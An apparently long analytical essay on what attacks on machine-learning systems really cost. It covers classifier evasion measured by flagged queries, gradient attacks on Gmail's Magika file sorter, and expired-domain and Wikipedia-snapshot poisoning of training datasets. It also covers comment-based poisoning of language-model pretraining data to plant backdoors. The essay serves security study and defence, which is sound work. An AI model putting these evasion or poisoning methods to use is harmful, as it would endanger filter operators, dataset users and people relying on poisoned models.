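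Research results in the same field often leave out the effort of developing an attack. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes an automated attack that completely evades a set of phishing detectors, tested earlier in *SpacePhish*, with 30 queries. That count excludes the work of designing 14 ways to change a page's HTML without changing how it looks or works, and of writing an algorithm to choose among them. An attacker would also have to do this work unless they could download the finished tool.

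The contest was also easier than real phishing in some ways. The detectors returned exact probabilities, and contestants could submit thousands of phishing pages without losing an account. Kaspersky points out that real products do not rely on HTML alone. But the contest was harder in that contestants could not alter a page's appearance, a rule that would have excluded almost every tactic on the 100 pages from July 2022.

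### When a query can get an account banned

Counting queries also treats each one as equally expensive, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. On a social network, however, a holiday photograph costs her nothing, while a picture that the filter recognises as pornographic may cost her the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore propose a different measure:

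cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of sending each one. Q_flagged is the number that the filter classifies as bad, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those. A query counts as flagged if the filter classifies it as bad, even when the filter is wrong. A picture of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography therefore counts, while a pornographic picture that gets through does not.

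Suppose each query sends one picture and costs one unit, and each flagged query costs another 1,000. An attack that makes 1,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs 501,000 units. An attack that needs 5,000 queries but is flagged only 50 times costs 55,000 units, about a ninth as much.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested five existing attacks in which the attacker sees only the filter's verdict. They used ordinary photographs and counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the photograph its correct label. At least half of each attack's queries were flagged. HopSkipJump, one of the more efficient attacks, typically needed 1,752 queries to get its change to a photograph down to a given size, and 953 of them were flagged. The older Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries, of which 3,843 were flagged.

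Much of this comes from the way the attacks search. The attacker has a picture that the filter blocks and an altered version that it accepts, and she looks for the point between them where the verdict changes. The fastest method is to test the halfway point, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. With 10,000 steps between the two pictures, this takes about 14 queries, of which about seven are flagged. She can instead start from the accepted picture and move one step at a time until the filter blocks the result. That may take thousands of queries, but only the last one is flagged.

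This is the same as the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. With one egg, you have to start at the bottom and try every floor. With two, you can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors you just skipped. For 10,000 steps, this method takes at most about 200 queries, two of which are flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks around this kind of search and reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The results depended heavily on how the attack measured changes to the picture. Their version of the RayS attack, which limits the largest change to any colour value, needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original but two to three times as many queries in total. Among attacks that measured change by straight-line distance, those with the fewest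 flags needed at least 350 times as many queries as the originals.

They also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of pornographic images, using 200 pictures. The original typically needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. The changes to the images were noticeable but left the content recognisable.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated how many accounts an attacker would need from the number of her queries that are flagged. They used Meta's published rules, which stop a user from posting for a day after seven violations. If the attacker abandons each account at that point, she needs about 12 accounts for the new version of RayS and 25 for the original, even though the original uses fewer queries in total.

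These account numbers are hypothetical. The service Debenedetti and colleagues attacked sells image checks to developers and expects to receive pornography, so it charges the same for every query and bans nobody for sending it. The limit of seven violations is also pessimistic, because a patient attacker could wait a day and continue until the tenth, which brings a 30-day restriction. That attacker would need eight accounts in one case and 18 in the other. Debenedetti and colleagues do not give a price for an account, so they do not state the cost in dollars.

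They do estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, assuming that the attacker's main expense is setting up accounts. They base this on the 1,000 photographs Facebook lets people put in an album, the 2,400 posts a day that Twitter allowed, and their guess that five to ten violations would get a Twitter account suspended. For some attacks, this range is too wide to show which version is cheaper. Their adapted version of HopSkipJump, for example, cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised the total from 1,752 to more than a million. Dividing the extra queries by the flags avoided gives a break-even ratio of about 3,300, so the adapted attack is cheaper only if the true ratio is higher than that.

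Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that harmless posts also use up an attacker's accounts or time. Some of the attacks designed to avoid flags make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. At ten violations per account, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. At 2,400 posts per day, the unflagged ones need about 400 accounts if the attacker opens a new one whenever she reaches the daily limit. If she instead keeps one account and waits until the next day each time, the attack takes more than a year.

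Salmani and colleagues let the attacker set the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of any other, and their method adjusts her search accordingly. If the two cost the same, she tests the point halfway between a version that the filter accepts and one that it flags. The more a flagged query costs, the closer she stays to the accepted version. The method reduced total costs by up to 40 percent in some settings.

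Even the improved attacks may be too conspicuous to use. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) calls the work on flagged queries a promising first step, but argues that a few hundred of them are enough to alert a defender. The formula also gives every flagged query the same weight, although on Facebook each one would set the attacker back more than the last if an early flag lowers the account's posting limit. And it gives a harmless upload little weight even if the automation layer would block the script that sends it. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider defences that look for patterns in a series of queries.

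An attacker who practises on a substitute model avoids all of these costs, but Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks succeed less often. She could make the substitute more like the real filter by training it on the filter's outputs, but collecting them would require uploading pictures that the filter flags.

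## A production malware scanner: when attackers can compute gradients

An attacker who has the target's own weights doesn't need a substitute model. For a time, anyone could get the weights of one of Gmail's components by downloading a free tool. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used that tool to attack Gmail's malware detection. The ten researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had the Gmail team's permission. They accept that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradients, but argue that using them would have made sense here.

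### A file sorter with public weights

Running the most advanced malware scanners on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail works in stages. It first looks for signatures of known malware. It then works out what type of file it has received and passes the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDFs or Windows programs. One of the tools it uses to identify the type is Magika, a small neural network. Magika recognised 113 file types at the time of the study, and it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and every file is a string of them.)

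If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. The attacker therefore only has to fool the network that sorts the files, which is much easier than fooling the specialised scanner. Magika's developers had never claimed it could resist attacks, and had invited people to send them examples that fooled it.

Google had published Magika with its weights, and Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail used the same version. They tested this by sending several files through Gmail, which behaved much like the public tool. An outsider could have run the same test. The weights were in fact identical, so an attacker could have known this component perfectly, including its gradients, while knowing little about the scanners behind it.

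### Thirteen bytes and one email

The team tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten of each type. They used the gradient to find the bytes that most affected Magika's answer, tried many replacement values, kept the most damaging change, and repeated. When they ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90 percent of the time. They then took seven common formats and changed only parts that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments. With 13 changed bytes they reached a 90 percent success rate on every format, and with more they reached 100 percent.

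These percentages count files that Magika assigned to the wrong type, not malware that Gmail delivered. To test the whole system, the team used a malicious PDF that popular antivirus products had already failed to detect. They also had to disguise it from older file-type software and remove ".pdf" from its name, because Gmail has separate rules for file names. Gmail delivered it to a second account that the team controlled. The recipient's computer might not be able to open a file with no extension, although one running Ubuntu could. The experiment shows that the complete attack was possible, but one PDF isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

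The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Nobody looks at the bytes of a file, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes does the same damage as malware with 13. Most common formats have room for more than 1,000 free bytes near the start. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this and use the count mainly to compare defences. They give no figure for hours or money. The weights were free and the search method was already public, so most of the development cost was probably the labour of someone who knew each file format well enough to alter it safely. Once that person had automated the changes for PDFs, altering another PDF would have taken very little work.

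### Attacking a copy

Google could make this harder by keeping Gmail's version private and publishing a different one. The attacker would then have to work on a substitute and hope her changes transfer, meaning they also fool Gmail's version.

Transfer works because models trained for the same job on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. Suppose the spammer from the earlier example trains her own filter and finds that "meeting" lowers a message's score. The real filter has probably also learned that "meeting" is common in honest mail, so adding the word is likely to work there too, but the attack fails if the real filter ignores that word. She can reduce this risk by training several filters and adding only words that lower the score in all of them.

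Nasr and colleagues collected 20 million files and trained substitutes for Magika. Changing ten bytes fooled the target 35 percent of the time when they designed the changes using a single substitute that differed from the target only in the random choices made during training. The success rate was 90 percent when they attacked the target directly, using its weights. With more substitutes, the success rate approached that of the direct attack.

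They also tried having the private model read slightly different parts of each file. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading different parts, could still succeed more than 90 percent of the time. She would need fewer substitutes if she first sent test files to find out roughly which parts the target read. Training the private model on altered files made it more robust to small changes, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99 to 97 percent when the training covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90 percent when it covered up to 15.

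The defence they settled on uses a secret key and one step from AES, a standard encryption method, to scramble the bytes in blocks of 16 before the model reads them. The developer trains the model on scrambled bytes, so it can still recognise file types, although further rounds of scrambling make it much less accurate. An attacker without the key has to train her substitutes on bytes scrambled in other ways, and changes that fool those models are much less likely to fool Gmail's. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

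In the test, the attacker knew everything except the key and the random choices made in training. She trained 512 substitutes with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. She succeeded 20 percent of the time when changing 50 bytes. Google has since deployed the defence in Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their paper still works there.

A 20 percent success rate would still be enough for someone who sends malware to thousands of people, if the rest of the system let it through. She could also change more than 50 bytes, and the paper reports that enough changes, even random ones, can fool the defended model. But the defence makes the attack harder, because she can no longer test a file against an exact copy of Magika on her own computer before sending it.

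### What gradients add to guessing

An attacker with the weights could also ignore the gradient and guess. In an appendix, Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker who follows the same procedure but picks candidate changes at random and keeps the best. They do not say how many more tries this attacker would need. They report that testing more candidates at each step helped the gradient attack, with diminishing returns at about 8,000, because the attack had already used the gradient to identify the important bytes.

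Magika reads 1,536 bytes, and each could take 255 other values, so there are 391,680 ways to change a single byte. If each step settles one byte, using the gradient to pick 8,192 candidates at each of 13 steps takes about 106,000 runs of the model. Trying every possible change at each step would take about 5.1 million runs, or 48 times as many. But an attacker without the gradient might not need to try them all. A random 8,192 would almost certainly include at least one of the best 0.1 percent. Whether that would be good enough depends on how much better the very best changes are than the rest of that 0.1 percent, which the paper does not report.

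Magika is fast enough to sort Gmail's attachments, so 5.1 million runs on the attacker's own computer would probably be cheap, unlike sending Gmail 5.1 million emails. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from having a private copy of the model, which lets her test as many changes as she likes unnoticed, though the gradient also makes the search faster.

In *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022) attacked Windows malware detectors with and without gradients. Against neural networks, a gradient search sharply reduced detection in 5 to 20 steps while adding at most 4 kilobytes to each file. Against a model built from decision trees, a search without gradients took 10 to 500 queries and added 700 kilobytes on average. Since the two searches had different targets, the results don't show how many queries a gradient saves.

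They also altered Petya, a piece of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), to fool the decision-tree model. They then uploaded it to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of commercial antivirus products. The number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40. This is only one file, and two thirds of the products that caught the original still caught the altered version, but the other 19 missed a file that the team had prepared without gradients and against a different model.

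### When the copy is a poor one

Nasr and colleagues' attacker knew a great deal about how Google had built Magika, even when she did not have its weights. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) knew much less about the models they wanted to test, which were sold by large technology companies. They did not know the training data, the kind of network, or the number of examples in each class, so they could not tell how to train a good substitute.

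To measure how much this matters, they trained 72 image models on three simple tasks: telling cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. The training pictures came from either Google or Bing, each model used one of three standard networks, and the smaller class made up between 20 and 50 percent of the pictures. The substitute and the target could match or differ in picture source, network and class balance, which gives eight cases. They ran nearly 13,000 tests with seven mathematical attacks and six simple alterations, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black box.

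The mathematical attacks worked best when both models used the same kind of network, even if their pictures came from different search engines. When the networks differed, most of these attacks failed almost completely. An attack designed to transfer did best, succeeding nearly every time in four of the eight cases on pictures of men and women. Transfer was much rarer for bicycles and motorbikes, which the models told apart almost perfectly.

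When only a fifth of the target's training pictures belonged to one class, attackers could easily make the target mistake that class for the common one, but the reverse was very hard. Malware and spam are often the rarer class in training data, so this imbalance may help an attacker pass them off as harmless. However, the finding comes from photographs and may not hold for programs.

The simple alterations usually did worse than the mathematical attacks, but they did better in about a quarter of the comparisons, mostly when the substitute and target used different networks. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of network she faces may therefore do about as well by drawing a black box on the picture as by using a gradient-based attack, although the box damages the picture more.

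Alecci and colleagues used a single substitute model to build each altered picture. The Gmail results suggest that an attacker could do better by training many substitutes, including some with different designs, but she would have to pay for the extra computation and find suitable data. It is easier to collect 20 million files than 20 million of a bank's fraud records.

### Targets that keep changing

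A substitute can also go out of date. Companies often retrain network intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in internet traffic, because ordinary traffic and attackers' methods change. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) tested how retraining affects an attack prepared in advance. They built three detectors and retrained them daily on traffic recorded in 2018. They gave the attacker the detector's exact gradients, but made her use them the same day, one day later or two days later.

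On the same day, the attacks reduced accuracy from more than 99 percent to between 15 and 84 percent, depending on the detector and the attack. After one retraining, accuracy recovered to at least 93 percent in every case, although the team had not trained the detectors on any of the altered traffic.

The recovery was less complete than accuracy makes it look. One of the detectors, a simple neural network, had originally caught all the malicious traffic. It caught only about half on the day of the attack and 88 to 90 percent the next day, so about one malicious connection in ten still got through. That could be enough for an attacker who can try again. The attacker in this test also did not try to prepare changes that would survive retraining, unlike Nasr and colleagues' attacker, who trained several versions of Magika to do so. The experiment lasted only three days and used detectors that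 the two researchers had built.

Retraining mainly increases the work each further attack takes, because the attacker has to compute new gradients and prepare her changes again. If the company publishes each new version, she can download it and rerun her software, but otherwise she may have no way to keep up. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that intrusion detectors are normally "invisible" to outsiders, and that anyone with enough access to watch the output could simply use trial and error. One of the three attacks they consider most practical relied on a substitute model, but assumed that the attacker had half of the target's training data. Another attack adds random bytes to the traffic. It needs no gradients and would probably still work after retraining, but its results are unreliable and it can make malicious traffic easier to detect.

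### Where gradients cost almost nothing

Gradient access is cheapest when a company publishes the weights of the same model it uses, as Google did with Magika. The attacker pays nothing for the model and can test attacks on it for as long as she likes. She still has to learn that the company uses it and get past any other checks.

Gradients can also be cheap to obtain when the model runs on the customer's own device, as part of an antivirus program or a phone app. Extracting the model from the software takes skilled labour, but one person can do it once for each version and share the result. Keeping a larger model on the company's servers may not solve the problem, because Hong, Carlini and Kurakin found that publishing a compact version for devices makes the original easier to attack.

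A shared base model gives attackers easy but less reliable access. Almost half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents built on someone else's model. If that model is public, an attacker can compute gradients on it, but the company's further training changes the weights. The closest evidence comes from Alecci and colleagues, who adapted standard networks to their own tasks and found that attacks transferred best between models with the same design. Those models probably also started from the same weights, but the researchers did not test how much that contributed.

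Without any of these, the attacker has to train substitutes from scratch or copy the target by querying it, and both can cost much more than a download.

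## Poisoning web-scale datasets for 60 dollars

Most papers on poisoning assume that the attacker can already alter some share of the training data, and then measure the damage she does. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how she would gain that control and what it would cost. They found that in 2023 she could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million captioned pictures, for $60. In earlier experiments, that share had often been enough for an attack to work.

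Their attacker has little skill or money and no inside knowledge. She needs only the list of web addresses that the dataset's maintainers publish. The attack is therefore a counterexample, at least in theory, to Raff and colleagues' view that poisoning is unrealistic.

### Why a dataset can change after someone has checked it

A large collection of pictures is expensive to store, and sharing it may raise copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B, a larger dataset from the same organisation, would take up several hundred terabytes. The maintainers therefore publish only each picture's web address and a caption. Anyone who wants to train a model on the pictures has to download them from the original websites. The free tool img2dataset can download all of LAION-400M in about three and a half days.

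The websites may change while the list stays the same. Suppose the maintainers find a photograph of a lighthouse, check that its caption fits, and add its address to the list. If the website's owner later puts a different picture at that address, everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and later users see different things at the same address.

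An outsider can do the same if she takes over the website, and she may not have to break into anything. People lease domain names, and when a blogger or a small company stops paying to renew one, anyone else can register it. The new holder can then replace the old pictures with her own. She doesn't need to know when her victims will download the dataset, because her pictures will already be there. But she can't change the captions or add entries to the list.

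Criminals already buy expired domains for other purposes. For example, they have taken over the old addresses of closed banks and of sites that supplied code to other websites.

### Where the 60 dollars comes from

To price the attack, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten datasets. They did this from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked whether a registrar, a company that sells domain names, was offering the expired domain. They left out names held by squatters, who buy domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive.

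Next, they ranked the domains by pictures per dollar. A $12 domain with 12,000 pictures would give the attacker 1,000 pictures per dollar, while a $10 domain with 50 pictures would give her five. She buys from the top of the ranking until her money runs out. The published figures use Google Domains' prices from July 2023.

For LAION-400M, 0.01 percent is about 40,800 pictures, which at $60 for all of them is roughly 0.15 cents each. For COYO-700M, a similar dataset with 747 million entries, the same $60 buys about 74,700 pictures at 0.08 cents each. These prices are for one year, after which the attacker has to renew the domains or lose them.

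The table shows what $1,000 would buy in six of the datasets. The figures in the last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Entries | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
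| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

The price per picture rises as the attacker buys more, because she buys the cheapest pictures first. In LAION-400M, $60 buys the first 40,800 pictures and $1,000 buys about 204,000. The extra $940 pays for pictures at nearly 0.6 cents each, about four times the price of the first 40,800.

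More of the domains in older datasets have expired, so an attacker can buy a larger share of the pictures, though that may still be very few. In FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, $1,000 buys about 610 pictures at $1.64 each, while in COYO-700M it buys about 747,000. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1 percent of its pictures.

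The paper's text and table give different figures. In the text, Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker "with a modest budget" could buy between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of ten datasets. The table lists shares from 0.01 to 0.61 percent for thirteen datasets. The range in the text matches the first version of the paper, which assumed a budget of $10,000, so the researchers probably forgot to update it. The table is the better guide to what $1,000 buys.

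Carlini and colleagues write in one place that $60 buys at least 0.01 percent of every dataset, but in another only that it "often" does. For LAION-2B-en, even $1,000 buys a minimum of only 0.01 percent, according to the table. The claim is safest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets they name in their summary.

### Choosing what the model gets wrong

An attacker who controls 40,800 pictures still can't cause every mistake she might want. Developers use datasets like LAION-400M to train models that match pictures to text. If thousands of pictures of apples have captions that mention apples, the model learns to connect the two. It can then classify a new picture by picking the label whose text matches it best.

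Suppose the attacker wants the model to label one particular photograph of a dog as an apple. She needs domains that once hosted pictures with "apple" in their captions, so that she can replace those pictures with the dog photograph. The domains with the most pictures per dollar may have hosted only pictures of car parts. She therefore has to choose domains by their captions as well as their price, and each useful picture is likely to cost more.

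Carlini and colleagues tried this on LAION-400M. They picked ten ordinary labels and, for each, found 1,000 images with suitable captions on domains that they could have bought for at most $1,000 in total. They then replaced all 1,000 images for each label with the same unrelated picture. They made these changes only in their own copy of the dataset, so nobody else received a poisoned picture.

In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, block harmless pictures. The filter was meant to catch pornographic and other unsafe images. They paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that the dataset's makers had marked as unsafe. The captions again came from domains costing less than $1,000 in total.

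The first attack succeeded for six out of ten targets. The researchers put the second attack's success rate at over 90 percent in the main text and at 90 percent in an appendix, which would be nine out of ten. The test was small, but it shows that an attacker can succeed without writing the captions. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker could change them, and had used datasets of only about 3 million pictures.

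Each target used 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset (the appendix prints this figure with one zero too many). This is a fortieth of the 0.01 percent that $60 buys, so the attacker's main difficulty is finding pictures with the right captions rather than getting enough pictures. The $1,000 limit covered 10,000 pictures for ten targets, or at most 10 cents per picture, compared with 0.15 cents when any caption will do. An attacker with a single target should need less than $1,000, but Carlini and colleagues don't give a separate price.

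Because training is expensive, they put the poisoned pictures for all twenty targets into a single training run, so the model saw up to 20,000 of them, or about 0.005 percent of the dataset. They used 1,000 identical copies of each target picture. A developer who removes duplicates before training would probably catch these, although an attacker could try altering each copy slightly to avoid this. Checking that each picture still fits its caption might also catch them.

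### Edits that last only minutes

The second attack in the paper doesn't require buying anything. Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and anyone can edit it, but volunteers and automated tools quickly undo most vandalism. Developers usually download a snapshot, a copy of the whole encyclopaedia that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals, instead of copying the live site. A malicious edit included in a snapshot stays there even if a volunteer removes it from the website a minute later.

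Wikipedia made its snapshots on a fixed schedule and copied the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when a particular article would be copied and edit it shortly before. An edit made at a random time would probably miss the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call the timed attack frontrunning poisoning, because the snapshot copies the malicious edit before moderators can revert it.

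To estimate how often the attack would work, the researchers studied 18 months of past edits to the English Wikipedia, up to June 2022, without making any themselves. Other users undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes, but roughly a third lasted more than an hour. From this and the uncertainty about when each copy is made, the researchers estimated that malicious edits could persist in 6.5 percent of articles.

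The 6.5 percent is best read as the chance that a well-timed edit makes it into the snapshot, or about one in 15. An attacker would need about 1,500 attempts to place 100 edits. She could improve her chances by trying the same article again or by choosing articles that few people watch. She couldn't poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia on her own, because she would have to edit every article and, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, Wikipedia would block her long before she finished. For 35 other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2.

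Carlini and colleagues don't estimate the cost of this attack. The edits are free, so the main costs would be labour and replacement accounts, as they are for a spammer on a social network.

### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, only one domain with more than ten pictures clearly fitted this description, and it belonged to a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement.

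In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. Website owners often resize or replace their pictures, so a change alone does not prove poisoning. The team examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious.

This is fairly good evidence that, by 2022, nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on the two datasets searched. A small attack would be much harder to find, since a sample of a few thousand domains out of 5.6 million could easily have missed 1,000 pictures spread over several domains.

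### Hashes and slower snapshots

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash with each entry. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one byte of the file changes the code. The downloader computes the hash of each picture it receives and discards the picture if the hash doesn't match the published one. An attacker who buys the domain can't produce a different picture with the same hash.

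One of the paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. Three more datasets came out without hashes even after the paper first appeared. The reviewer is right that the defence was already well known, but that doesn't help a developer whose dataset lacks it.

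One practical reason to leave hashes out is that checking them also discards harmless pictures. The research team still had the original 3.3 million pictures of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. About 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched the originals exactly. A developer who kept only pictures with matching hashes would have lost the other 1.8 million, nearly all of which had probably changed for innocent reasons. Some hashes tolerate small changes such as resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes this check too.

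The team warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include hashes, among them LAION-400M and CC-3M. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. Hashes help only if downloaders check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. According to a copy of img2dataset's documentation, the tool computes a hash for every picture by default, but comparing it with the published hash is a separate setting.

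Hashes also protect only against changes made after somebody computed them. If an attacker had already bought a domain and put her own image there, the hash would match the attacker's image.

Wikipedia can't use hashes in this way, because its articles are supposed to change. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in a random order instead. If this took 24 hours, and vandalism lasted two and a half hours on average, a malicious edit would miss the snapshot about 90 percent of the time. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make during that time. Volunteers and tools undo about half of the vandalism within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would reduce the vandalism in the snapshot to a fifth. Neither method would stop an edit that looks reasonable to a moderator.

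### What changed by 2025 and 2026

In October 2023, OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets* informally checked again for cheap expired domains and concluded that control over such datasets was "within the grasp of many". In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), lists expired domains among the risks the guidance covers, and Periop Leader (2025) reports that the guidance advises data users to verify hashes.

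According to CPO Magazine, the guidance covers both split-view and frontrunning poisoning. The magazine says malicious actors "have been seen using" these methods, which goes further than anything Carlini and colleagues found. It also says a domain can cost as little as tens of dollars, which may be true but is not the price of a successful attack.

Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, though apparently not because of poisoning. In January 2026, Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, stopped publishing the mid-month snapshots and now provides only one a month, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities (Wikimedia, 2026). It also started publishing files from a new system, which it considers more stable. Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes how this system generates the files from a stored table of wiki content.

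The new system could make the timing of each copy harder to predict, but Wikimedia doesn't present it as a security measure. The old system also still produces a file of current articles, which many existing tools rely on. The 6.5 percent estimate is for the 2022 snapshots and may be too high or too low for those from 2026.

Wikipedia also makes up a tiny share of the training data of some newer language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Wikipedia's share at 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training dataset. Nearly all the rest came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and hopes that some end up in the archive.

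They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of pages. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of the planted comments remained after software had extracted the text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those also got through the filters that remove unsuitable documents. Multiplying the three figures gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker would therefore have to try about 770 pages for each one that reached the training data. If she wanted 250 poisoned documents, which other researchers found was enough for a backdoor, she would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated tools could do this, but they didn't post any real comments and don't estimate the cost. Many of the websites might block her or delete her comments.

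Graf and colleagues found that buying adverts wouldn't work as a poisoning attack, because the text that the crawler collects doesn't include the adverts' content. Such an attack would have been easier to price, since anyone can buy an advert.

### Expenses missing from the price

The $60 covers only the domain registrations. An attacker also has to find the domains, and Carlini and colleagues don't report how long this took. At the team's limit of 500 lookups per second, a computer could check all 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M in a little over three hours. Writing the software, collecting prices and choosing captions would take longer. If a programmer spent five days on this and her time was worth $200 a day, the labour would cost $1,000, about 17 times as much as the domains. Most of that is development cost, so a second attack would be much cheaper.

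Hosting is probably a small expense. If ten people a month each download all 40,800 pictures, at 100 kilobytes per picture, the server sends about 41 gigabytes a month, which an inexpensive server could handle.

Testing the attack could cost much more than buying the domains. Carlini and colleagues trained their model on 16 A100 machine-learning processors but don't say for how long. If the run took a week and each processor cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be nearly $5,400, about 90 times the price of the domains. An attacker could skip the test and rely on the published results, but four of the ten misclassification attacks reported there failed.

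The attacker also needs somebody to download the pictures after she buys the domains. To measure how often this happens, the team bought six expired domains from each of the ten datasets and recorded the requests they received. To exclude search engines and other visitors, they counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of the pictures on those domains and mostly requested pictures from that dataset. For CC-3M, 64 of the 2,401 addresses recorded in a month met these conditions.

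Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. LAION-400M accounted for at least ten a month. At that rate, a $60 purchase would reach about 120 downloads in a year, or 50 cents per download. The maintainers have since added hashes, and anyone who checks the hashes is safe from the attack. People also rarely download the largest datasets whole, and the smaller selection they often take may not include the attacker's pictures.

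Nobody knows who made these downloads or what they did with the pictures. A download for a student's class project counts as much as one for a company's model with millions of users. Even if a company trains on the poisoned data, later training may weaken the effect. Graf and colleagues planted biased text in the training data of small language models, then trained the models further to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one eleven times as large kept less than 15 percent. These figures may not apply to models trained on pictures.

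## Poisoning counted in documents and devices instead of percentages

How hard it is to poison 0.01 percent of the training data depends on where the data are. In LAION-400M, it would have meant replacing about 40,800 pictures, which an attacker could have done for $60. If the data are on a hundred million phones, the attacker has to get control of 10,000 phones. Percentages have made attackers look too powerful in research on models trained across many phones, and too weak in research on large language models.

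### A million phones for 1 percent

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that never leave their owners' devices. Google uses it to improve the word suggestions in Gboard, its phone keyboard. A central server sends the current model to a small random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting change to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the model, and picks new phones for the next round.

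The server can't check data it never sees. An attacker who controls some of the phones can feed them false examples and let the normal software compute the update, which is called data poisoning. If she can break into the phones' software, she can write the update herself. This is called model poisoning, and is more powerful because she can send any numbers.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the attackers assumed in earlier research with those a real service might face. It found that earlier studies of attacks meant to make a model worse overall let the attacker control 20 to 50 percent of the participants, usually in simulations with only 50 to 100 participants.

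In a simulation with 100 phones, 25 percent is 25 phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so these would cost about $625. The table applies the same price to a service with a hundred million phones.

| Share of phones | Number of phones | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 million | $625 million |
| 1% | 1 million | $25 million |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | $2.5 million |
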